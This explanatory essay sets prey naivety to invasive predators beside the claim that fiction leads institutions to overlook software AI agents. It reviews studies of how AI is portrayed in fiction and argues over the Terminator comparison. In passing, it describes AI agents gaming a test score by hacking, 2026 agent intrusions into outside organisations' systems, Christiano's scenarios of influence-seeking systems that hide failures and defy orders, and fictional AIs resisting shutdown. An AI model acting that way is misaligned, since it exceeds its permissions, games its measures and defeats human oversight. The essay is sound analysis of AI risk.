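# Science fiction and the recognition of AI threats

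## The archetype hypothesis in ecology, and the claim about institutions

Science fiction has portrayed thinking machines as a danger for about a century. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up against the people who made them. The *Terminator* films are the example most people think of today. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act with little supervision, so it now matters in practice whether these stories help people recognise a dangerous machine or teach them to look for the wrong one.

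When a foreign predator arrives in a new habitat, some native animals flee from it, while others don't react and are eaten. One explanation, the archetype hypothesis, is that prey respond to an unfamiliar predator only if it resembles a type they have experience of. Applied to human institutions such as ministries, companies and the voting public, the hypothesis becomes a claim that films have taught them to expect a hostile, human-like robot, so they will fail to respond to a program with no body and no malice. Ecologists have tested the hypothesis in animals for about two decades, and the results are more mixed than the claim about institutions suggests.

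### Why some prey ignore a new predator

Ecologists call the failure to respond to a new predator as a threat "prey naivety". Cox and Lima (2006), in *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*, used it to explain why introduced predators seem to do more damage in lakes and rivers than on land or in the sea. They argued that freshwater prey are more isolated. Continental land animals have repeatedly met foreign species as ranges shifted and regions joined up, so a new predator rarely differs much from one their ancestors had to avoid. Similar mixing, they suggested, may have protected most marine prey. But dry land separates river systems, so a freshwater fish may live one valley away from a kind of predator that its lineage has never met.

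Islands isolate their animals in the same way. Diamond and Case were among the first to blame the naivety of island species for the havoc that foreign predators cause there, according to *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, a paper on New Caledonia's reptiles. For lakes, *Testing the prey naiveté hypothesis* (Sharpe, de Lira and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Lake Victoria, where cichlid fishes diversified for tens of thousands of years without any large fish-eating fish. After the Nile perch arrived in the 1950s, 40% of the lake's endemic cichlid species disappeared within two decades. Biologists often attribute this loss to naivety, but they have assumed the naivety more than they have measured it.

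The archetype hypothesis says where naivety should stop. An archetype is a set of species with a similar niche, form and behaviour towards prey, and an animal that knows one member should respond to the rest. A marsupial whose ancestors lived with dingoes, for instance, should be wary of domestic dogs. That holds for bandicoots on the Australian mainland and not for their island relatives, according to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*

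Carthey and Blumstein, in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, give two answers to how similar a new predator must be to a familiar one to count as the same archetype. The practical one treats each taxonomic family as an archetype. The other, which they take from Cox and Lima, defines an archetype as "the set of predators against which a given suite of antipredator adaptations is effective". Taken literally, the second definition makes the hypothesis impossible to refute, because whether the newcomer belongs to a known archetype is decided by whether the prey's defence works. A real test has to fix the measure of resemblance beforehand, by family, body size or hunting method. The same problem arises if someone decides after the event that an AI system "did not look like the films".

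Sharpe and colleagues did fix it beforehand. Peacock bass, large Amazonian fish that chase their prey by day, escaped from a pond into Panama's Chagres river system in 1967. The main native predator there hunts by ambush at night and belongs to another family, so the researchers classed the bass as a new archetype for local prey. They caught a small native fish, *Astyanax ruberrimus*, at one site the bass had invaded and one it had not reached. They put the fish in tanks in groups of three and, after five minutes, injected one of four liquids into the water: distilled water, skin extract from the prey's own species, water in which the native predator had been kept, or water from a tank that had held a bass. Then they scored fright behaviour such as dashing, freezing and hiding.

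Fish from the invaded river responded to the scent of bass and fish from the uninvaded stream did not, as the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment was small, with two sites and 70 trials, and only one of the two populations responded to the native predator. Sharpe and colleagues accept that the two populations may differ in ways other than their experience of bass.

Another result important for the human case is that the fish responded consistently to the skin extract, which signals that something has injured a neighbour but not what. Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010), in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions*, base their account of naivety on the difference between specific and general cues. A specific cue, such as the smell of one predator, identifies that predator but is useless against an unfamiliar one. A general cue, such as damaged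 flesh or any large moving object, works against unfamiliar predators too, but it causes many false alarms, which take time away from feeding. Prey that can escape at the last second can wait for the specific cue, while prey that cannot escape so easily do better to run from anything suspicious.

An animal may respond to a new predator without an archetype. Carthey and Blumstein set the archetype hypothesis beside seven others, including the "labelling" hypotheses, according to which prey react to features that many predators share, such as large forward-facing eyes or the sulphurous smell of digested meat. Some animals are afraid of anything new.

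### What happened when ecologists pooled the evidence

Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments from 40 studies at 47 sites around the world in a meta-analysis, *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*. Prey were naive towards exotic predators in fresh water and in the sea, but not on land. Cox and Lima were therefore right about lakes and continents, but wrong to expect most marine prey to be safe. Naivety was strongest where the newcomer had no native relative in the same genus, as the archetype hypothesis predicts. It also faded with time. On average, prey may need around 200 generations, or two centuries for an animal that breeds once a year, before they show antipredator behaviour towards the newcomer.

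Naivety may not be the main cause of the damage alien species do. Paolucci (2013) compared the effects of native and alien predators and herbivores on native populations and found that the aliens did more harm, but that the harm did not differ between water and land, or between islands and open systems. If naivety were the main cause, the harm should be greatest where prey are most naive.

The sharpest challenge comes from *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 26 studies, containing 134 experiments, on how 36 species of small mammal react to the scent of medium-sized predators. The mammals were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. The predator's size relative to the prey, a rough measure of how dangerous it is, predicted wariness, but its resemblance to native predators and the number of generations since its arrival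 did not. Carthey, whose framework with Blumstein includes the archetype hypothesis, is a co-author. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* similarly found that desert mammals grew more vigilant at the scent of fox both in Australia, where foxes arrived in the nineteenth century, and in North America and Israel, where foxes are native.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Wallach and colleagues looked only at land mammals, and Anton and colleagues had also found no overall naivety on land. Wallach and colleagues also excluded laboratory animals and populations that did not already share their range with the predator, so their result concerns naivety that persists. They accept that naivety at first contact is well supported. The two analyses do disagree about the effects of resemblance and time, and the evidence on land favours Wallach and colleagues, who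 controlled better for how dangerous each predator was.

Neither analysis could include prey that failed to respond and died out. The survivors may look quick to learn partly because the slow learners are gone.

Prey can learn quickly. Wallach and colleagues describe burrowing bettongs, small Australian marsupials, that became warier within 18 months of exposure to cats. If institutions resemble prey at all, ecology gives reason to expect trouble when a new kind of threat first arrives, followed by adjustment, but little reason to expect a lasting failure to recognize it.

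### Seeing the predator and still getting eaten

A prey animal may recognise a new predator as dangerous but respond in a way that doesn't protect it, such as freezing in front of a hunter that finds its food by smell. Ecologists call this suboptimal defence. Like naive prey, these animals get killed, but they also give up feeding time or grow the wrong kind of armour.

One marine food chain contains both failures. According to *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, native clams do not recognise an introduced crab as a threat, while the crab recognises a native predator but its response does not protect it. The evidence includes a tethering test in the field, in which researchers tie animals in place and see how many the predators take. A laboratory tank can show whether an animal reacts to a scent, but it takes a test like tethering to show whether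 the reaction keeps the animal alive.

The human counterpart of suboptimal defence would be an institution that takes AI seriously but prepares for the wrong version of it. For example, a government might write strict rules for humanoid robots and require an emergency switch on each one, while the systems that do the harm run as copies in several data centres. The government would have spent money on a defence that did not protect it, but an observer who asked only whether officials worry about AI would score it as a success.

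### The claim about institutions

Applying the archetype hypothesis to machines or governments is an analogy, because this ecological work covers neither. Only evidence about people can show whether the analogy holds.

The analogy depends on a contrast between embodied AI and software agents. An embodied AI has a physical body, as a robot or an android does. A software agent has no body and takes actions on computers and networks to reach a goal, often as many copies at once. A typical example is a language model (a program trained to produce text) connected to tools that let it run commands, open accounts and send messages. Such an agent can do damage without hating anyone. For example, if it is told to get the highest score on a test, it may break into the computer that keeps the scores.

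Stated in full, the claim has three links:

1. Fiction shows a narrow type of AI: embodied, hostile and human-like.
2. This portrayal shapes what the public and officials expect a dangerous AI to be.
3. That expectation makes institutions miss or misjudge software agents.

All three have to hold, because films could be full of robots, and people could picture robots when they hear "AI", without this changing the daily work of a security team or a regulator.

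The claim about fiction would fail if a fair sample of films, series and novels contained plenty of bodiless programs that pursue a goal without malice. The sample would need weighting by audience, since an obscure novel is unlikely to mislead a minister. A researcher would also have to score body, hostility and human likeness separately, because a character can have one without the others. The malevolent supercomputer in many stories, for example, wants to kill people and talks like a person but has no body. Someone who grew up with these stories would already have part of a template for a software agent.

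The claim that fiction shapes the dangers people expect from AI would fail if people who watch many robot films expected the same dangers as people who watch few, or if people named fraud and hacking as readily as killer robots when asked an open question about AI. A correlation between viewing and expectations would not prove the claim, because people who already fear machines may choose to watch films about them. An experiment that assigns films at random avoids that problem, but it measures the effect of one film after an hour or a week, while the claim concerns a lifetime of films.

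The link from expectation to institutional failure is the hardest to test. Institutions also overlook things because nobody kept the logs, nobody had the authority, or the one person who understood the system was on leave. In those cases, an agency that had never heard of robots would have missed the same AI agent. Evidence for the link would have to show that the fictional picture affected the decision itself, for example that an official ruled out an AI system because nothing on the scene looked like one. Failures with ordinary causes would count against the link, as would prompt recognition by people who grew up on the same films. The claim can be tested against the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems.

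### Three ways to misrecognise a threat

"Miss or misjudge" covers three forms of misrecognition. People may fail to notice a threat, mistake it for something else, or notice it and dismiss it.

An unnoticed threat, such as an agent that copies files for a month while nobody looks, is the counterpart of prey naivety. Security staff mostly work from general cues, such as a login at an odd hour or data leaving a network in bulk. These are the institutional equivalent of the scent of an injured neighbour, and they do not depend on any idea of what an AI looks like. Where such monitoring is good, fiction can do little harm at this stage. It can do much more where detection relies on somebody thinking "this might be an AI".

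Staff misidentify an AI threat when the alarm goes off but they blame a human hacker, a disgruntled employee or a software bug. Some of their response will still work, because a stolen password needs changing whoever stole it, but other parts will not. Investigators who believe they are after one person may look for a motive, wait for that person to sleep, and stop looking once they have closed one account out of several hundred.

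Dismissal does not fit the archetype hypothesis, which predicts the opposite. Prey are more likely to run from a newcomer the more it looks like a familiar predator, but a warning about AI can fail because it resembles something familiar. The listener recognises the plot and treats the warning as entertainment. A person who accepts both explanations can account for any outcome, blaming the films for silence about software agents (too unlike the films) and for laughter at warnings of a machine revolt (too like them). The claim is useful only if its proponents specify in advance which mechanism applies to which kind of warning.

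### Where the analogy strains

Prey get their templates from real predators, through inheritance or learning, and encounters with those predators correct mistakes. A bird that does not fear snakes leaves fewer chicks. Most people's template for a dangerous AI comes from writers, who had to attract an audience but were not rewarded for accuracy. This is the best reason to think that humans could be worse off than the fish in the Chagres, because a fish that knows only ambush predators has at least learned something true about them.

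However, people can revise a template without being attacked. An official can read an incident report in an afternoon, argue with a colleague, and change a procedure the next week, so Anton and colleagues' 200 generations have no equivalent here. Institutions also divide the work of noticing threats. Each fish in the tank had to recognise the bass or rely on its neighbours' fright, but in a ministry one analyst with the right idea may be enough, provided that someone with authority listens to her. An average taken across the public may therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular institution will fail. Even if most people in a survey picture a metal skeleton, an institution's security team may be competent.

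False alarms also affect institutions differently from prey. An animal that flees when there is no threat loses a meal, while an agency that raises a false alarm loses credibility, so its next warning is taken less seriously. Sih and colleagues' reasoning suggests that prey rely on specific cues when they would lose a lot by over-responding. By the same logic, an official with a reputation to protect has a reason to wait until a threat looks unmistakable, and could wait a long time if their idea of an unmistakable threat comes from films.

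## Arguments that fiction misleads about AI, and arguments that it prepares us

People who write about the risks of AI have argued about the *Terminator* comparison since at least 2007. Some want journalists to drop it because it gives readers a false picture. Others think the picture is roughly right and that the public could have a much less accurate one. Another worry is that even a sound warning may fail because it reminds people of a film. These writers have measured little, but they explain how fiction could have the effects that the claim about institutions requires.

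### Why a story shifts judgement without being evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, brings up advanced AI, the first reply mentions *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that these stories are a bad place to start the discussion. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story.

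Writers choose stories that will hold an audience. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly dies out, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Bostrom wrote that this may be much more probable than heroes driving back an army of robots, but would not be much fun to watch. For the same reason, writers favour a villain that holds a grudge and can be beaten over a machine that is indifferent to people or wins immediately.

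A novelist also has to choose specific details, while a forecaster can give a 30% chance to one outcome and 20% to another. Yudkowsky includes a short parody with percentages attached to every sword and crowbar to show how unreadable a story written like a forecast would be. Each added detail makes the whole plot less likely. If a plot has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Audiences don't notice this because they remember the details as a single story with one title.

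Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. He suggests that a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of about one to 2¹⁰⁰. Gathering 98 bits in its favour would raise the odds to one to four, and a handful more would make it nearly certain. Almost all the work is therefore in finding reasons to consider this future out of all the possible ones, and a person who starts by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that work.

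His complaint about *Terminator 2* is that the film is "not believed, but it is available". Its viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war, but people use the film as if it were a historical case from some planet similar to Earth. Psychologists call this habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind the availability heuristic. He adds that people build categories in the same way. After seeing a few Borg, the cold cyborgs of *Star Trek*, viewers may expect anyone with a computer link to the brain to be cold as well. This is close to the archetype hypothesis, except that all the known examples are fictional.

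*The Matrix* also brings to mind a long war between two sides, so people discuss who will win. They pay less attention to questions Yudkowsky thinks matter more, such as how many kinds of mind an AI could have and how much depends on the way people build the first AIs.

The essay is weakest on the size of the effect. Yudkowsky says that glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates and asks how much more havoc a two-hour film could cause, but that larger effect is a guess. His three footnotes cite Bostrom, George Orwell and a novel by Robert Pirsig, but no experiment. A defender of science fiction can also reply that somebody has to propose scenarios before anyone can weigh them, and that novelists propose many. Yudkowsky answers that in practice people stop at the stories they remember and do not imagine scenarios of their own.

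People who laugh at AI warnings tend to overlook that, by his rule, a film is not evidence either way about whether machines will turn on people. If there are good independent arguments for a scenario, it is no less plausible because a screenwriter thought of it earlier.

### The slow loss of control that films leave out

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), sketched two ways AI could go wrong that the usual plot omits. His *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the stereotype, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought things would probably not go wrong this way.

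In the scenario Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", nothing attacks anyone. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that can be measured. A police force can use it to reduce reported crime, which is not the same as reducing crime, and as the technology improves the gap between the two widens until the force is hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a time people notice such problems and fix the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for anyone to fix. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a point when most people agree that things have gone badly wrong.

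Institutions in Christiano's scenario are worse off than prey facing an unfamiliar predator. The prey can still react to the scent of an injured neighbour, but the failing system also produces the institutions' reports of harm. An official who understood AI perfectly and had never seen a science fiction film would have much the same difficulty. Fiction could make this failure worse by leaving people waiting for an attack, but it could hardly be the main cause.

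The route Christiano calls "going out with a bang" does end in destruction. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because good scores lead people to rely on it more, so people cannot tell it from a system that simply does its job by looking at scores alone. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack made it impossible for people to recover from the systems' failure. Christiano adds that people could lose control in much the same way without any open catastrophe, if military leaders one day gave an order and found it ignored.

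In the comments on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording led readers to think that these futures contained no robot armies. He cited a *Vox* article in which Dylan Matthews took "influence" to mean the power to persuade people. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and accepted that his second route "really is more like Terminator". But he did not want to put the armies first, arguing that by the time robots are killing people, the chance to prevent it has long gone, and that humanity is in trouble with or without a literal army.

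Matthews set out to correct the film picture, under the headline that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator. In doing so he left out the physical force that Christiano had meant to include. So an alternative story can also hide part of a danger. Another commenter, Wei Dai, feared more generally that a vivid account of one risk can stick in readers' minds until they think it is the only one. He also thought the stereotype was still quite plausible. Christiano had similarly written in the post that with fast enough progress his expectations would come to look more like the caricature.

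### How a novel could affect an official

Two political scientists, Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic Experiences*, propose a way that films could affect the work of officials who know that films are fiction. They draw on psychological research into "narrative transportation", or absorption in a story. Green and Appel (2024) review that research in *Narrative Transportation*, including work on persuasion and on misinformation and its correction. According to *Synthetic Experiences*, people absorbed in a story process its events somewhat as if they had witnessed them, and can later draw on them as if on experience. This can change their beliefs, strengthen beliefs they already hold, or displace better information. The editor of the journal that published the article, writing on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), described stories that mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out.

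Daniel and Musgrave's main case is Tom Clancy, whose thrillers they connect with the foreign policy of the Reagan and Bush years. Members of Congress cited him in debates, and journalists asked him to comment almost immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Daniel and Musgrave chose to study the top of government because sceptics would least expect novels to matter there. They argue that even the most senior officials have limited time for carefully checked information, so some of what they know about the rest of the world must come from other sources.

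Their article also gives an example that bears more closely on behaviour. The television series *24*, in which torture works, affected American military interrogators so strongly that officials asked the producers, without success, to show it failing. The interrogators already knew who the enemy was, but the series changed their idea of which methods worked. This is closer to suboptimal defence than to prey naivety. If AI films affect officials in a similar way, the clearest sign may be the countermeasures those officials choose.

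*Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) collected responses to the theory, several of them critical. David Sylvan objected that people may have read Clancy because they already held his views, and that citing a novel does not show that the novel changed anyone's mind. He added that people who spend many hours on video games almost never come to think ordinary life resembles the game. Kathleen Brennan thought Clancy was too obvious a choice because everybody already knew about his influence.

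Valerie Hudson, in the same symposium, questioned whether any one story still reaches enough people. A fictional reference helps an official persuade colleagues only if they recognise it, and in 2003 the Pentagon had to arrange a showing of *The Battle of Algiers* because so few officers knew it. *Terminator* is probably easier to recognise than almost any other film, since "Skynet", the name of its hostile computer system, needs no explanation in most offices. Her other objection, that people take in hundreds of stories that contradict one another, is harder to answer, and Daniel and Musgrave themselves expect the effect of any single story to be slight. For AI, this means that one famous film proves little, and that the stories people take in would have to lean the same way overall to have much effect.

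In their reply, Daniel and Musgrave suggest comparing how audiences respond to familiar but purely fictional elements and to unfamiliar but accurate ones. A version for AI would ask officials how credible they find a robot revolt and an accurate account of an unfamiliar kind of software agent. If they found the revolt more credible, that would be direct evidence that fiction had shaped their expectations.

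### Shared visions and the options governments see

An official may also get a picture of AI from campaigners or investors. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos that offer such pictures. It treats them as "sociotechnical imaginaries", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for visions of a desirable future that a society shares and builds into its institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, calls for an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology and markets left free to grow. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on harm to marginalised communities and defends the right not to build a system at all.

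Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each manifesto treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They see the same assumption in law. The 2023 US executive order set a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for training a model, which ties danger to size. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, though a "low-risk" system may do harm in a setting nobody foresaw.

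A rule of this kind can leave a gap even if no one was picturing a robot. An official who expects danger from one enormous model may pay little attention to a thousand copies of a smaller one, which could do more damage on a given day. So even if officials' idea of an AI threat is too narrow, it might not come from films.

The paper does not show that the manifestos caused the laws. It covers one text for each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, media exposure or some other channel. They recommend interviews to find out. Lawmakers could instead have copied fixed risk classes from the way they already regulate machinery and medicines.

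### The case for the *Terminator* comparison

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as skluug defends the comparison with *Terminator* that Yudkowsky rejects. The Forum is a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, many of whom work on AI risk. Skluug argues that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, that it may not share their goals, and that rogue AI is both a plausible plot and a real concern for these same reasons. In skluug's view, telling a worried listener that the risk is nothing like *Terminator* discards an idea the listener already understands.

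Critics of the comparison between AI risk and *Terminator* usually say that such films show a machine that hates humanity. Yudkowsky and the podcast host Sam Harris made this complaint in 2018, and the journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar one in 2021. According to skluug, they have the film wrong. In the first *Terminator*, Skynet attacks because it classes all people as a threat, and in the sequel it attacks when its operators try to shut it down. Writers on AI risk call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 turns on the crew after they discuss switching it off, because it thinks that being switched off would endanger the mission. Other stories do contain machines that hate people, as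 skluug concedes.

Malevolent supercomputers such as Skynet and HAL could give viewers part of a template for a software agent. Skynet sends robots to fight but is itself a computer network.

But many viewers don't seem to remember the films accurately. Piper and Harris, who talk about AI risk in public, recalled the motive as hatred and malice, and Matthews wrote that humans in the film had built Skynet on purpose to slaughter people. If they misremember the motive, a busy official is unlikely to remember it better. The archetype claim depends on what people remember from a film, which may be little more than a metal skeleton with a gun.

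The same post accepts that *Terminator* shows a broadly fair fight, in which the machines never do anything especially clever, and explains that there would be no film if people had no chance. It concludes that real AI risk would be "worse than Terminator". This concession is important because the film's error can mislead people planning a response. Someone who expects a fair fight also expects to see it begin and to have time to organise.

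The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids to support the view that stories can prepare us. After a comet struck Jupiter and made the news, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention at about the time that work on tracking asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. The case is encouraging, but the films' effect is hard to separate from that of the real impact, which people had just heard about. Film asteroids also look like real ones, so the films gave people an accurate template. Ord was not optimistic that this success could be repeated for other catastrophic risks.

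The broader argument is that a rough template is better than none. Somebody who has seen *Terminator* knows that a machine might resist being switched off, and may ask who can stop it and what it has access to. Even specialists need some picture to think with. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely risk scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. An audience member then asked whether he thought of AI systems as very clever little green men whom people could plug into a phone or a car factory. He called this a reasonable image, depending on what one associates with little green men.

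The strength of the argument depends on what people would rely on without films. Members of the public may have nothing else to go on. A security team already works from general cues such as strange network traffic, and would be worse off if films replaced any of them. A partly wrong template also has drawbacks, as suboptimal defence does for prey.

### When the resemblance discredits the warning

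A listener may understand the danger of AI accurately and still dismiss it as science fiction, because the warning sounds like a plot. Piper said in the 2021 interview that if people think of robots that hate humanity and a lone time traveller who stops them, they will find the whole subject ridiculous. Advocates who fear this reaction tend to insist that the real risk is nothing like the films.

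According to skluug, denying that AI risk resembles *Terminator* does not work. People find the film silly largely because it is about an AI exterminating humanity. If an advocate denies the resemblance and then describes an AI exterminating humanity, listeners wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. skluug also calls the denial fundamentally dishonest where the resemblance is real. The post recommends admitting with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, then standing by it. This advice is plausible, but the post includes no test of it on an audience.

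One reasonable argument for dismissing warnings about AI is that films cause false alarms. Suppose experts would warn of a danger 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A listener who first gave the danger a 10% chance should raise that to 50% on hearing the warning. But if growing up on robot films made the experts warn half the time even when there was no danger, the same warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 17%.

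The calculation is sound, but it applies to a warning that comes without evidence the listener can check. When the speaker provides server logs, or a test that others can repeat, the listener can examine those, and the influence of films on the speaker no longer matters much. The calculation also doesn't establish the false-alarm rate, which people who dismiss warnings usually assume. In his manifesto, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, Andreessen links critics of technology with outdated *Frankenstein* and *Terminator* tropes. This associates the critics' warnings with fiction without showing that fiction produced them.

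### Telling the explanations apart

If films have taught people to look for the wrong thing, a software agent will probably go unnoticed. If films have given people a rough but useful template, people will probably be alert early but misdirect some of their response. If warnings lose credibility because they resemble films, people will probably understand the warnings but discount them.

| Effect of fiction | Reaction to a quiet software agent | Reaction to a warning of machine revolt | Finding that would count against it |
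|---|---|---|---|
| It hides the unfamiliar | Staff do not notice it, or blame something else | They take it seriously | People with and without the film picture spot software agents equally well |
| It gives a rough template | They worry early, but prepare for robots or for one machine with an off switch | They take it seriously and prepare | Worry about film robots does not carry over to software |
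| It discredits warnings | They listen to a plain report and discount one that sounds like a film | They recognise the plot and discount it | Plain and film-like versions of the same warning win equal belief |

An experiment on wording could distinguish between the last two rows. A researcher would write two accounts of one real incident with identical facts, one in the language of a security report and the other with phrases that recall a film, and assign them to officials at random. If fiction discredits real warnings, officials should believe the film-like account less. If fiction provides a useful template, they should believe that account at least as much and act on it more, and the kind of action they took would show how well their response fit the incident. For example, requests for a shutdown button on a system that runs as hundreds of copies would suggest that officials were picturing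 the threat in *Terminator*.

Neither account can be used to test whether people miss a threat, because both tell the reader that an AI was involved. A researcher would instead need to show staff the raw traces of an incident, such as login records and network traffic, and ask what caused them. The researcher would count how many named an AI agent as a possible cause, and compare staff who picture robots when they hear "AI" with equally trained colleagues who do not. Without the comparison, a low count might show only that nobody had told the staff such agents existed.

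Real institutions leave similar evidence. Incident reports record when staff noticed something and what they first took it for, budgets and rules show what the institutions prepared for, and minutes sometimes record why they set a warning aside. A minute in which an official calls a warning science fiction is, on its own, weak evidence that fiction influenced the decision, because the official may have had other reasons, such as cost, and used the phrase to end the discussion.

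## How AI is portrayed in fiction and in news pictures

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, scored 115 fictional AIs that first appeared between 1912 and 2019 separately on body, hostility and human likeness. The scores only partly support the claim that fiction shows a narrow type of AI that has a body, is hostile and looks human. Nearly all the AIs have bodies, but many do not look human, and as a group they lean towards friendliness.

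### What the counts show

Osawa and colleagues worked with six critics and a writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, who picked influential or unusual works. Two experts then scored each AI on a five-step scale from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how physical it was and how closely it was connected to a network. For human shape, an animal-like AI scored 0.25 and one with a part such as a neck or a hand scored 0.75. The two experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.86 out of 1. The researchers then used a clustering method to sort AIs with similar scores into four groups, which they named.

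| Group | Number of AIs | Physical body | Human shape | Friendliness | Network connection | Acting as a crowd | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.01 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.11 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.28 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

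The averages, weighted by group size, are 0.88 for having a physical body, 0.49 for human shape and 0.73 for friendliness. The groups did not differ significantly in friendliness, and the one that includes Skynet scored almost as high as the one that includes Astro Boy. The machine group comes closest to depicting harm without malice. Its members do one job and often damage society because they cannot adapt. But they are less intelligent than people, so there is no danger of them outwitting anyone.

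The sample overstates how varied fiction is. Where several AIs were alike, the experts kept only the original, so many imitations of one killer robot would count as a single AI. The sample also contains 93 novels and only seven films, although many more people see a successful film than read a typical novel. Nearly half the works are Japanese, which may explain some of the AIs' friendliness. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines of Western stories with friendlier Japanese ones such as the robot cat Doraemon.

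Networked AI first appears in the sample in 1970, in Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, which describes a service much like the internet that runs over telephone lines. From 1996 onwards it is the largest group, with 11 of 29 works, against seven with human-like AIs. The exact share is doubtful because the paper's text counts 37 works after 1995. Still, people who read recent science fiction have probably come across an AI that has no face and runs a building or a city.

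The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the 2018 report that is the source for the contrast with Japan, also found a strong tendency to give fictional AIs human form. It summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts and does not count examples itself, but it gives reasons for the tendency. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals and so use themselves as the model for any other intelligence. Writers often give machines jobs that humans do, such as a servant's or a translator's. Film and television also need AI characters with bodies so that actors can play them.

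Chris Noessel adds a practical reason why so many fictional AIs look human in *Gendered AI* (2019), a series of posts on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces. He sorted 327 AI characters from films and television, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Upgrade* (2018), into nine kinds of embodiment, ranging from "disembodied" through "architectural", where he puts HAL, to "indistinguishable from human". He notes that many characters fall into the last kind, which is the cheapest to make. One line of dialogue can establish that an actor is playing a robot, while a costume, a puppet or an animated face costs money. Audiences also read emotions more easily in people than in machines.

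Viewers who see a robot pass for human learn that a dangerous machine may be hard to spot. That lesson is useful, but it makes them suspicious of people they meet and doesn't teach them anything about programs running on servers.

Noessel's data also show that an AI without a body can still seem like a person. Among characters whose gender is shown only by a voice or a pronoun, he counted five male characters for every female one, although filmmakers could have given them no gender at all. Noessel coded everything himself and says he may have made errors. He looked for well-known titles, which is an advantage here because those are the ones the public has seen.

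The largest sample on AI hostility in films comes from Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a 2025 newsletter analysis whose writer trained a model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI characters appear in about 15% of mainstream films this decade and are villains about half the time, a share that has stayed steady for seventy years. The analysis was not peer reviewed, and plot summaries give limited evidence about a character, but the error would have to be very large for AI characters to be villains nearly always.

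The same writer listed the most influential AI films by counting how often other Wikipedia pages link to them. Many of those from the 1970s and 1980s centre on humanoid robots, and the recent ones centre on superpowered robots in franchises such as Marvel's. He calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a remarkable outlier. If films should be weighted by influence, AI with a physical body is even more prominent than in the Japanese critics' selection.

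*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) uses a program to group passages from the synopses of 113 films, 565 pages in all, by the words they share. The largest group, with 27% of the classified text, contains words typical of a gunfight ("grab", "fire", "door", "shoot") and comes mainly from the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The second largest, with 22%, is about AI supporting human heroes and comes mostly from *Star Wars*. Stories about AI as part of government or the military, such as *Colossus* and *WarGames*, make up only 8%.

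Those percentages measure text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The keyword search also picked up films with little or no AI, including *Edward Scissorhands* and *The Imitation Game*, a biography of Alan Turing. But the software separated stories about an individual machine from stories about a system although no one had set it to look for that difference, which suggests that the plots really do differ in this way.

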